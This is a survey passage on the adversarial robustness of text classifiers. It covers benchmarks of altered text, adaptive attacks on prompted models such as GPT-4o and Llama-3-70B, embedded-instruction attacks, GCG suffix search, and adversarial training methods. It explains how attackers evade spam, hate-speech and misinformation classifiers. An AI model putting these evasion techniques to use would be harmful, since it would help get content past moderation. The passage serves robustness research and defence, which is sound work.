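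## Benchmarks of altered text and the results of recent language models

Researchers tried the attacks described so far on different classifiers, with different texts and rules, so the success rates are hard to compare. A benchmark of altered text gives every classifier the same test. Its makers run the attacks once, discard the altered texts that fail their checks and publish the rest. Anyone can score a new model on the published texts, but these are tailored to the models the makers attacked and may miss a new model's other weaknesses.

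### Fixed sets and fresh attacks

Static evaluation uses texts prepared in advance. In adaptive evaluation, the tester runs the attack again on each classifier and lets that classifier's answers guide the search. Suppose an attack on an older model g found the altered text x_g. A static test checks only whether the new classifier f mislabels x_g. If x_g is one of the permitted versions S(x), then

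$$\mathbf{1}\{f(x_g)\neq y\}\;\le\;\max_{x'\in S(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}$$

The error on a fixed set can therefore never exceed the worst-case error on the same original texts, and it may be far lower.

Lan and colleagues measured how often altered texts that fool one model also fool others. They searched for changes to characters, words and sentences that would fool Jev, which, like a prompted classifier, receives its task and list of answers in words. They then gave the same 10,093 altered texts to five similar models without searching again. The table gives success rates per original input. Because an edit can change the right answer, they also calculated a checked rate, which counts a success only if two other language models both give the original answer to the altered text.

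| Model | Film-review sentences (SST-2), checked | SMS spam, checked | All tasks, unchecked | All tasks, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (the model attacked) | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| KEV | 34.0% | 18.4% | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| AutoTrust | 24.5% | 16.3% | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| OpenJEV | 16.7% | 10.2% | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| Bosun | 31.9% | 43.9% | 38.9% | 22.5% |
| Liquid D1 | 38.8% | 16.7% | 51.9% | 19.5% |

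On SST-2, Jev's accuracy fell from 98% to 26% under attack, which implies that it classified 49 of 50 unaltered sentences correctly and 13 of 50 altered ones. OpenJEV's accuracy fell from 96% to 80%. Nobody searched for texts that would fool OpenJEV, so its smaller fall does not show that it is more robust.

The check removed about half of the apparent errors for Jev and a larger share for some other models. It may also have removed some real errors, because an altered text that misleads both Jev and one of the two checking models counts as invalid even if a person would still give it the original label.

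*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much searching for an effective alteration adds to an attack's success. On a sample of 465 pairings of a question with an attack method, a single proposed alteration overturned 13.1% of Jev's correct decisions. The figure rose to 43.2% when the attack could use Jev's answers to improve its proposals. A fixed set of first attempts would have missed more than two thirds of those errors.

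Of this benchmark's 862 reference answers, 586 began as answers that Jev had given consistently over ten runs. Three language-model agents agreed with nearly all of them, so using Jev's answers probably had little effect on the results unless the agents share Jev's mistakes.

Fixed texts can still transfer well between models. The full set from Hu and colleagues overturned 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions and between 34.0% and 51.7% of those made by eight other models. A low score on a fixed set with reliable labels is therefore good evidence of a weakness, but a high score is much weaker evidence of robustness. Developers can also raise a model's score by training it on the published texts, but this may do little to protect it against a new attack.

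### AdvGLUE and its filters

In *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), Wang, Xu and colleagues built a fixed set called AdvGLUE from five GLUE tasks: sentiment (SST-2), duplicate questions (QQP), matching questions to answers (QNLI) and two entailment tasks (MNLI and RTE). They applied 14 attack methods. Some misspelled words, as in "fo01ish", or used programs such as TextFooler and BERT-Attack to replace them. Others rephrased sentences or added distractions such as random web addresses. The set also includes examples written by people, including Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. The test portion has 4,978 items.

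The automatic attacks searched for texts that fooled BERT, RoBERTa or an ensemble of RoBERTa models. Wang and colleagues kept an altered text only if it fooled all three, and they rejected word-level changes that affected more than 15% of the words. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining text, which entered the benchmark if at least four of them gave it the same label as the original.

Wang and colleagues report that around 90% of the automatically generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Their breakdown supports a weaker claim, because automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples before any annotator saw them, for not fooling the other models or for changing too many words. Of the remaining examples, 30% to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed, and another 20% to 30% because the annotators chose a different label.

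At the midpoint of each range, the automatic filters would cut 1,000 generated examples to 300. The workers would reject 180 of those (60%), leaving 120, and nobody would have judged the other 700. The 60% may be too high for automatic attacks in general. If an edit changes the correct answer, all three models are likely to change their answers too, so the first filter favours invalid examples. The result still agrees with the human studies of word substitutions, which also found that many apparent successes are not errors by the classifier.

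The table shows average scores on the original tasks and on AdvGLUE. All six models are the large or largest versions in their families and were fine-tuned on GLUE's ordinary training examples.

| Model | Original texts | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |

Most of AdvGLUE consists of texts that had already fooled three models, so these gaps of 32 to 52 points do not show how far an attacker could lower accuracy on ordinary texts. On SST-2, TextFooler initially succeeded on 95% of the sentences that those models had classified correctly, but after filtering, its successes covered only 9% of them. The benchmark contains examples from that 9% and leaves out the sentences for which TextFooler produced nothing usable. This selection helps explain why BERT scored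 33.0% on the sentiment part, below the 50% expected from guessing.

A fixed set can therefore also make a model look less robust than a fresh attack would. The direction of the bias depends on how closely the tested model resembles those used to select the texts. BERT and RoBERTa were at a disadvantage against the other four tested models because earlier fine-tuned copies of both had been used in the selection. But ELECTRA, which was not used in the selection, still scored lower than RoBERTa. It scored 14.6% and 20.2% on the two halves of MNLI, well below the one third expected from guessing, so different models shared some weaknesses.

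### People as attackers and newer target models

*Adversarial NLI* came closer to an adaptive evaluation. Annotators wrote sentence pairs to fool a model, and after each round the researchers trained a stronger model for them to try to fool. The published benchmark, however, is a fixed set of these pairs.

People can write new sentences that require reasoning about numbers, negation or what a pronoun refers to, whereas a word-substitution program can only edit existing ones. AdvGLUE includes 193 pairs from *Adversarial NLI*. DeBERTa got 22.8% of these right, compared with 65.1% on the texts that TextFooler had altered. The second score is an average over five tasks, however, and four of them have only two labels, which makes them easier to guess.

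AdvGLUE++, from 2023, again uses programs to alter text, but targets newer models. Its items come from five word-level attacks on Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B, early chat models with openly available weights. The attacks used the probabilities these models gave to each possible label. The set has 38,054 items, many more than AdvGLUE.

### Prompted classifiers on the fixed sets

In April 2025, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues tested prompted models on both benchmarks in *aiXamine*, requiring each model to answer with one of the permitted words. Neither benchmark contained attacks aimed at the four commercial models in the table.

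Deniz and colleagues do not report accuracy on the unaltered texts, so the first column gives results from the closest substitute, another of their tests. In that test, a program misspelt words and added spaces in SST-2 sentences without trying to fool any model.

| Model | SST-2, untargeted misspellings | SST-2, AdvGLUE | SST-2, AdvGLUE++ | Five tasks, AdvGLUE | Five tasks, AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
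| GPT-4o | 92.9% | 66.2% | 77.9% | 71.1% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.6% | 67.6% | 75.9% | 75.6% | 55.8% |
| Grok 3 | 94.5% | 79.7% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 92.0% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 76.8% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o scored 27 points lower on AdvGLUE's film-review sentences than on the misspelt ones. Judging by the percentages, the AdvGLUE test had 148 sentences, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance does not explain the difference. But other models had already misclassified AdvGLUE's sentences, and some may have been difficult before anyone altered them.

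The models may also have seen the test items during training. Deniz and colleagues used 576 AdvGLUE items, far fewer than the 4,978 in the test set, whose labels Wang and colleagues keep private. The 576 are probably the development set, which anyone can download with its labels. The original GLUE sentences have been public for even longer. A model that had memorised an original sentence and its label would have an advantage, because the altered version has the same correct label. Deniz and colleagues report no test for whether the models had seen these items or the original sentences, so the scores may overstate how well the models handle unfamiliar altered texts.

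Scores on altered texts are hard to interpret without clean scores. GPT-4o scored 50.4% on AdvGLUE's MNLI items, compared with 77.7% for Gemini. The alterations may have affected GPT-4o more, or its way of separating "maybe" from "no" may have differed from that of MNLI's annotators. R1-Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning examples, scored 0% on AdvGLUE's sentiment and RTE items, where guessing would give about 50%. A likely explanation is that it did not answer in the required form, which has little to do with robustness.

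The low averages on AdvGLUE++ are hard to interpret. All four commercial models scored between 43% and 48% on its RTE items, compared with 88% to 91% on the RTE items in AdvGLUE. The models may share a weakness that the newer attacks exploit. But faulty labels would also lower the scores of several good models in the same way, and Deniz and colleagues describe no human filtering of AdvGLUE++.

All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores do not show how the general-purpose frontier models of 2026 would perform. The results for Jev are newer, but Jev is specialised in choosing among given answers.

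### Attacks aimed at prompted classifiers

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B directly. They started with spam, hateful posts, toxic comments and fake news that the models had classified correctly, and tried to alter each text so that the models would classify it as harmless or true. The table compares the success rates of their adaptive attack with those of PromptAttack, an older method that has a language model make standard changes such as typos, synonyms and paraphrases.

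| Texts | GPT-4o, older attack | GPT-4o, adaptive attack | Llama-3-70B, older attack | Llama-3-70B, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 1.0% | 51.5% | 0.0% | 63.5% |
| Other spam | 0.0% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 61.3% |
| Hate speech | 0.0% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 0.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 86.0% |
| Fake news | 1.2% | 65.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The adaptive attack overturned about half of GPT-4o's correct decisions on spam and nearly all of those on hate speech. A tester who used only the older attack would have concluded that both models were almost immune.

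The true rates are probably lower, because a language model, not a person, judged whether each altered text was similar enough to the original. Sultana and colleagues found that Llama's ratings could be unreliable. In a simpler version of their attack on spam, Llama rated many altered messages as highly similar to the originals even though they were only short fragments of them. A message without its sales pitch may no longer be spam, in which case the classifier would be right to let it through. GPT-4o's ratings were more reliable. Even if half of the successful attacks against GPT-4o on spam were invalid, about a quarter of the messages it had caught would still get through.

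Prompted classifiers also have their own weakness, which is that the model receives both the instruction and the text to classify as words, so it may take words in the text as instructions. Across the five collections, attacks that exploit this succeeded on 38% to 100% of texts with Llama-3-70B, but on at most 5.8% with GPT-4o. According to Sultana and colleagues, the models differ because OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's text.

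A model that handles reworded text well can still be vulnerable to added text that is meant to act as instructions. Lan and colleagues tested 30 models on a smaller selection of attacks. GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M had the lowest error rate on reworded texts, at 11.4%, but gave the attacker's chosen answer in 55.3% of the cases with added instructions.

### Misinformation and Arabic text

Most of these benchmarks use English sentences from a few familiar datasets. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) uses tasks closer to content moderation. Its benchmark, BODEGA, tests classifiers that detect strongly partisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. BODEGA supplies 400 to 416 original texts per task and a common scoring method, but the attack programs run separately on each classifier. The score depends on whether the label changed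 and how similar the altered text is to the original.

In one case, a recurrent network classified a sentence as containing propaganda with 95% confidence. BERT-Attack tried 26 rewordings and changed "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given the hysteria of the left", after which the network classified the sentence as free of propaganda. The new word changes the sentence's logic, but the loaded term "hysteria" remains, so the original label is still reasonable. A check on meaning alone might have rejected this example, even though the network's new label is wrong.

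Newer models did not always do better under these attacks. Przybyła and colleagues found that attacks were sometimes more successful against Gemma, a language model from Google, than against BERT. The largest difference they observed was 27%. They also point out that in the original TextFooler experiments, a fake news classifier resisted attack better than classifiers for topics or sentiment. Robustness measured on film reviews may therefore be a poor guide to robustness on news.

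In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) fine-tuned five BERT-type models to classify Arabic tweets as positive or negative. One attack inserted diacritics, the vowel marks that everyday Arabic writing usually omits. Others replaced important words with a language model's suggestions, swapped conjunctions for similar ones, or paraphrased the whole text.

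| Model | Clean accuracy | Diacritics | Words replaced | Conjunctions changed | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 81% | 36% | 14% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 60% | 97.5% | 14% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 70.7% | 73.5% | 22% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 47.8% | 83% | 28% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 50% | 55% | 11% |

No model was the most robust against every attack. Adding diacritics barely affected MARBERT but caused AraBERT to get almost every text wrong. The tweets used for fine-tuning contained no diacritics. Alajmi and colleagues suggest that MARBERT's varied pre-training text, which included dialects and mixed scripts, helped it handle unusual characters. AraBERT did best when the attack replaced important words.

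The character and word attacks produced separate texts for each model, but all five models received the same paraphrases. The paraphrases caused the largest average drop in accuracy, 76 points, but they also changed far more of the text, 83% on average. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the idea that fresh attacks are more damaging. A summarising model wrote the paraphrases, and in an example that Alajmi and colleagues give, a sentence saying that a friend is someone who comforts you in hard times loses the part about comfort. If many tweets lost the words that expressed their sentiment, their original labels no longer applied. Alajmi and colleagues report automatic similarity scores but no labels from human readers, so the size of the real effect is unclear.

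### Accuracy and manipulation in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers accuracy and manipulated inputs for systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that filter job applications. Providers must declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The system must also resist outsiders' attempts to change its output by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make the model err.

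The article sets no minimum accuracy under attack and requires no benchmark of altered texts. A provider could declare an accuracy of 92% on unaltered text and give separate evidence of protection against manipulation. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

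## Adversarial training and model size

A developer who knows how attackers alter texts can add altered texts to the training data. In adversarial training, the developer builds these texts to fool the current model and builds new ones as the model improves. Early results with text were modest. Pruthi and colleagues continued BERT's training on successful attacks and gained only about a point of accuracy under one-character changes. Later methods did better by using less computation to find damaging changes or by searching more widely for them. One large study measured how the benefit of adversarial training depends on model size.

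### Minimising the worst loss

Ordinary fine-tuning looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on texts as people wrote them. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each text with the highest loss over its permitted versions S(x):

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(x',y;\theta)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization. The expression being minimized resembles the worst-case error, but it uses the loss instead of counting mistakes because training needs a quantity that changes gradually with the weights.

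Suppose a review has three permitted rewordings and there are two possible sets of weights. Set A gives a loss of 0.05 on the original and 0.10, 0.10 and 1.50 on the rewordings. Set B gives 0.20 on the original and 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40 on the rewordings. Ordinary training favours set A because it counts only the loss on the original. The min-max objective favours set B because its worst loss is 0.40, compared with 1.50 for set A. With two classes, a loss above 0.69 means a wrong label, so an attacker can use the third rewording to fool a classifier that has set A's weights, but no permitted rewording fools one that has set B's.

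Finding the maximum takes the most computation. An attacker can follow the gradient on a photograph and change every pixel slightly, but a word can't be changed slightly in the same way, because there is no word halfway between "good" and "fine". Yoo and Qi (2021) point out in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that if each of N words has M substitutes, there are (M + 1)^N − 1 altered versions. For a 20-word sentence with eight substitutes per word, that is about 10¹⁹.

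A greedy search avoids most of these versions but is still slow. Yoo and Qi found that TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, or nearly five hours, on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The search also has to be repeated during training, because the weights change and an alteration that was the worst earlier may become harmless. Three passes over 20,000 reviews would need 60,000 searches, which would take twelve days at that speed, compared with about an hour for ordinary fine-tuning of BERT.

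### Small changes to embeddings

One way to avoid the search is to alter the embeddings instead of the words. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, add a set of small numbers δ to the embeddings of a text and keep its overall size, or norm, within a limit ε. They increase the loss in steps:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\!\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert}\right)$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, α is the step length, and Π scales δ back to size ε whenever a step makes it larger.

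In the earlier example, "good" has the embedding (0.8, 0.1) and the gradient there is (−0.4, 0.2). A step of length 0.1 moves the embedding to about (0.71, 0.14) and raises the loss by roughly 0.045. No word in the example has this new embedding, and the closest is still "good", so the correct label should not change. Computing the step takes one forward and one backward run of the model, however many substitutes each word has.

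Taking several adversarial steps finds a higher loss than taking one, but each step needs its own forward and backward run. Zhu and colleagues estimate that ordinary multi-step adversarial training takes about ten times as long as normal training. In FreeLB, the backward run that computes the gradient for the embeddings also supplies the gradient for the weights, with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all the steps and then updates the weights once, as though the batch had contained several altered copies of every text.

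Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, also change the embeddings, but they penalise any change in the model's output, whether or not the new output is wrong. For a classifier, the penalty for moving from probabilities P to probabilities Q is

$$\ell(P,Q)=\sum_k (P_k-Q_k)\ln\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

In SMART, if a small change to a text's embeddings lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.88 to 0.80, the penalty is about 0.05. For each text, SMART takes the largest penalty that such a small change can produce, multiplies it by a constant and adds it to the ordinary loss. SMART also penalises weight updates that change the model's predictions too abruptly, which helps the model keep what it learned in pre-training.

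Both methods were designed mainly to raise scores on ordinary texts, and they did. FreeLB raised the GLUE score of the smaller BERT model from 78.3 to 79.4. SMART raised the same model's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, which has only 2,500 training examples, but just from 92.9% to 93.0% on SST-2.

Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only in embedding space. For CoLA sentences, they searched for the largest rise in loss that a small change to the embeddings could cause. The median was 0.00014 after FreeLB and 0.00061 after ordinary fine-tuning. They describe their adversary as strictly stronger than one that edits text, since it can reach embeddings that no word has. But this holds only if ε, the limit on the change, is large enough to include real word replacements. In the example, "fine" is 0.22 away from "good" and "bad" is 1.3 away, so an ε of 0.1 excludes both.

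### Training on altered words

Yoo and Qi's attack, A2T, also uses real words but searches for them faster. Ranking words by gradient, as A2T does, cut TextFooler's time on the 1,000 reviews by about half. A2T also uses a smaller network to check sentence similarity, and with both changes it took 5,988 seconds, about a third of TextFooler's original time.

The training method built on A2T begins with one ordinary pass over the data. Before each of three further passes, it attacks training texts in random order until the successful attacks equal 20% of the training set. It then trains on these and the unaltered texts together:

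$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(x,y;\theta)+L(x_{\text{adv}},y;\theta)\big]$$

where x_adv is the altered text that the attack found. Generating the texts in advance saves memory, because the attack and the training do not have to share a processor. The disadvantage is that the altered texts can be almost a full pass out of date when the model trains on them. FreeLB computes new changes for every batch.

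Training BERT and RoBERTa on texts generated by A2T reduced the attack's success rate by up to 70%. It also gave some protection against A2T-MLM, a variant that takes its replacement words from a language model, and training on A2T-MLM gave some protection against A2T. Testing against a different attack is better than repeating the one used in training, but these two are similar, since both replace single words and rank them in the same way.

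Yoo and Qi also collected 1,000 altered texts that had fooled an ordinary BERT model. The adversarially trained BERT labelled over 70% of them correctly on IMDB and Yelp. These were fixed texts, so the figure probably overstates the protection.

Yoo and Qi also tested ordinary data augmentation. They translated training texts into German and back, which produced paraphrases without using the classifier. Adding these paraphrases to the training data often lowered the success rate of attacks, so some of the benefit of adversarial training may come from training on more varied wording. On MR, the smallest dataset, however, augmentation could make the models less robust.

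### Defences under one protocol

Published defences are hard to compare because researchers test them against different attacks. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran the same tests on ten existing defences and an improved version of FreeLB, using BERT as the classifier. An attack could try at most 50 substitutes per word and change at most 30% of the words in an AG News text or 10% in an IMDB text. It could query the model at most 50 times per word of text, and each altered text needed a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 to the original. The researchers attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table shows BERT's results without a defence and with four of the defences. "Altered texts added" means training on the results of a word-substitution attack.

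| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Altered texts added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |
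| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |

FreeLB++ removes FreeLB's limit ε and takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Each step has length α, so t steps can move the embeddings by at most about tα, and the number of steps now determines the size of the region the search covers. Li and colleagues tested the limit separately with the simpler multi-step method that FreeLB builds on. Increasing ε from 0.01 to 0.1 raised accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 21.8% to 43.6%, and removing the limit gave 45.2%. The original limit was evidently too tight to cover many of the replacements that attackers use.

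A wider search did not help against every attack. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, FreeLB++ was about two points less accurate than FreeLB, a difference within the margin of error for 1,000 texts. Too many steps also reduced accuracy, probably because the changed embeddings no longer resembled the original text. Even with FreeLB++, TextFooler overturned 46% of correct predictions on AG News and 51% on IMDB. Some of these reversals were not real errors, since a similarity limit of 0.84 allows many replacements that change the meaning.

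Several defences looked stronger in earlier papers because their developers had trained them on the attacker's own list of synonyms. ASCC, for example, trains the model on mixtures of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. Its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 39.0% with the attacker's list and 28.2% with a different one. The lower figure is more useful because a real defender cannot choose the attacker's list.

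The way a classifier reports its confidence can also make a defence look stronger. SAFER classifies many copies of a text, each with words randomly replaced by synonyms, and combines the results. Under the TextFooler attack on AG News, its accuracy was 31.8% when it averaged the scores of the copies and 78.6% when the copies voted. The votes are often nearly unanimous, so an attacker sees no change when changing a word brings the classifier closer to an error. Li and colleagues suspect that this explains the higher accuracy, and recommend testing such systems with averaged scores.

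### Model size without a defence

All the classifiers in that comparison were built on one size of BERT. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether larger models are harder to fool. They used ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, all pre-trained on the same public collection of about 300 billion tokens. They also used models from Alibaba's more recent Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. They added a classification layer to each model and fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples per task.

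Two of the tasks were recognising spam emails and judging IMDB reviews. In two others, Helpful and Harmless, the model had to decide which of two conversations showed a more helpful or a less harmful assistant. The remaining two were artificial tasks in which the model had to decide whether two passwords were the same (PasswordMatch) and which of two words was longer (WordLength).

The main attack added a suffix to the end of each text, a string of tokens that a search had chosen to cause an error. The search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts with ten arbitrary tokens. In each iteration, it uses the gradient to list the 256 most promising replacements at each position, tests 128 single-token changes drawn from these lists and keeps the best. GCG needs access to the model's weights. Wallace and colleagues found their universal triggers with a similar search, but here GCG fitted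 a separate suffix to each text, which makes the attack stronger. In one example, an automatic message about a failed download ended with words including "honesty debtors rheumatoid". Such a suffix should not change the correct label, and Howe and colleagues checked this by hand on a sample of texts.

On IMDB, ten iterations of the GCG attack overturned almost 100% of the smallest Pythia model's correct predictions but less than 20% of the largest model's. Size did not reliably help on spam, where the attack's success rate rose between 124 million and 6.7 billion weights. It made no clear difference on WordLength. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on spam.

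Clean accuracy did not reliably predict robustness. On IMDB, it rose from 86.1% to 95.5% across the Pythia family, and the larger models also resisted attack better. On WordLength, it rose almost as much, from 87.6% to 96.0%, but robustness did not improve. On spam, even the smallest model was right 98.0% of the time, so clean accuracy did not show how differently the models would behave under attack.

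More iterations made the attack succeed more often against every model, and the increase was smooth. If ρ is the success rate and κ the computation spent on the attack, Howe and colleagues found that the results roughly followed

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. With a = 0.5, for example, an attacker who quadruples the computation doubles the odds, which raises a success rate of 10% to about 18%. Larger models usually had a smaller a when Howe and colleagues measured κ as a fraction of each model's pre-training computation.

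### Training against optimised suffixes

Howe and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned classifiers adversarially, using Pythia models of every size and Qwen2.5 models up to 7 billion weights. The training ran in rounds:

1. Attack training texts with GCG, using the current model, and add 200 altered texts to a pool.
2. Assemble 1,000 training examples, with up to 800 from the pool and the rest from the original 20,000 unaltered texts.
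3. Train the model on these examples, save a copy and start the next round.

In the first round, the training set has 200 altered texts and 800 unaltered ones, and by the fourth the proportions have reversed. From then on, the pool is larger than needed, so the procedure favours texts that are recent or still give a high loss. The search also grows from 8 to 64 iterations per text. Without this increase, the attack would soon stop finding errors and the model would have nothing new to learn from.

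On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Five rounds use only 5,000 training examples, compared with 60,000 in the original fine-tuning, but searching for a suffix for a single text can require more than 8,000 runs of the model (64 iterations with 128 candidates each).

Larger models needed fewer altered texts to learn, but each round took more computation, and they needed more computation in total than small models to reach the same success rate. Models that were more robust at the start remained more robust, though the gap did not grow. The protection also held when the test attack ran for 128 iterations, twice as many as in training. This test should have revealed whether the models had only learned to resist short searches, although an attacker could run the search for much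 longer.

### Suffixes, insertions and prefixes

An attacker can use a method that the developer did not train against, so Howe and colleagues tested the trained models with BEAST, a black-box attack weaker than GCG. BEAST builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time, keeping the seven best candidates at each step. Training against GCG protected models of every size against BEAST. Training on a weaker attack, random suffixes, gave less protection against GCG. It lowered GCG's success rate against small Pythia models from above 95% to below 75%, and helped larger ones less.

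Howe and colleagues also changed where GCG inserted the added tokens. When it inserted them 90% of the way through the text, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness on spam, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model size was reliably protected. They ran this last test with only one random seed because it required a lot of computation, so the exact rates are uncertain.

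The failure matters in practice because a spammer writes the whole message and can put the extra words anywhere. Similarly, the reading-comprehension models could learn to ignore the last sentence because the distracting text always came there. Developers can address this by varying the position during training, but that covers only the positions and kinds of text they thought of.

### When both sides spend more

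If attackers and defenders both get more computing power, the question is whose spending has more effect. Howe and colleagues plotted the computation a developer spends on adversarial training against the computation an attacker then needs for a success rate of 2%. Both axes are logarithmic. On such a plot, a straight line with slope s means that

$$\text{attack computation}\propto(\text{training computation})^{s}$$

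With a slope of 1, the attacker must double the search each time the developer doubles the training. With a slope of 0.5, the attacker needs only 1.4 times as much search, so after ten doublings the developer would be doing 1,024 times as much training as before and the attacker 32 times as much search. On the spam task, the slopes were below 1 for every Pythia model, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. The slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

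Howe and colleagues nevertheless think that larger models might reverse the attacker's advantage. The lines for larger models lie further up and to the left on the plot, so an attacker needs more computation for a given amount of training. If developers keep increasing model size and adversarial training, and this shift continues, attacking a model could eventually take more computation than defending it, even if each model's slope stays below 1.

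This is an extrapolation from models with at most 11.6 billion weights. Part of the shift also occurs because every query to a larger model takes more computation. The developer needs more computation too, both to train the classifier and to label each text.

The plot also compares the developer's compute for training once, which protects every text, with the attacker's compute for a single text. An attacker who needs a new suffix for each of a million messages therefore needs a million times that compute, but one who finds a suffix that works on many messages avoids most of it. Developers may be able to use less compute as well. Howe and colleagues note that GCG is an inefficient way to find training examples, and that training on changes to a model's internal numbers, as FreeLB does with embeddings, might move the slopes in the developer's favour.

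### The cost in clean accuracy

Computer vision researchers widely expect adversarial training to reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. Zhu and colleagues cite losses of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, two standard image datasets. An argument by Ilyas and colleagues offers a reason. If some features predict the label but are easy for an attacker to change, a model that stops using them loses useful evidence.

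For text, the results on clean accuracy are mixed. FreeLB and SMART raised it. In tests by Li and colleagues, FreeLB++ also raised it, by 0.6 points on AG News and 1.1 on IMDB. ASCC lowered it by 2.2 and 4.3 points on the same datasets. Yoo and Qi found that training with A2T could improve clean accuracy, but that A2T-MLM tended to reduce it. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, clean accuracy usually stayed level or rose.

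Differences in the altered texts may explain much of this. Yoo and Qi warn that A2T-MLM's replacements, like BAE's, often change the meaning. If "superb" becomes "dreadful" and the training set still labels the review positive, the model learns a false association. GCG's gibberish suffixes leave the original text intact and seldom resemble anything in ordinary emails, so a model can learn to ignore them without losing useful evidence.

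The effect of adversarial training also depends on the strength of the alterations. Li and colleagues found that the clean accuracy of FreeLB++ was highest with 5 steps and its accuracy under attack was highest with 30, so a developer who picks the number of steps by clean accuracy alone would use too few for the best protection. Small changes seem mainly to help prevent the model from memorising the training texts, which improves results on ordinary inputs, especially when labels are scarce. Larger changes give more protection but begin to blur differences that the classifier needs.

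### Adversarial training with few trainable weights

FreeLB and A2T adjust all of a model's weights, whereas many developers now train only a small part of them. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) combined adversarial training with LoRA, adapter layers and BitFit, which trains only the constants the network adds at each layer. For each batch, they computed the gradient at the embeddings, moved every number in the embeddings by 0.0001 in the direction that raises the loss, and trained the small set of weights on the result. This takes one extra forward and backward pass per batch.

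They tested it with the encoder DeBERTaV3 on a small part of Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 types. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding adversarial training to each fine-tuning method.

| Fine-tuning method | Clean | Words replaced | Words deleted | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +23.6 | +18.8 | +18.7 | +17.1 |
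| BitFit | +16.0 | +11.2 | +12.8 | +11.3 |
| Adapters | +13.3 | +9.4 | +9.8 | +6.2 |
| All weights | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the adversarial examples have a more focused effect when few weights can change, and that a fully trainable model is more likely to overfit them. The table does not clearly support a special gain in robustness. With every method, accuracy rose more on clean questions than on altered ones, so the gap between the two grew, by about five to six points for LoRA. The simplest reading is that adversarial training helped the small sets of weights learn the task from very few examples, and accuracy on altered questions rose along with it.

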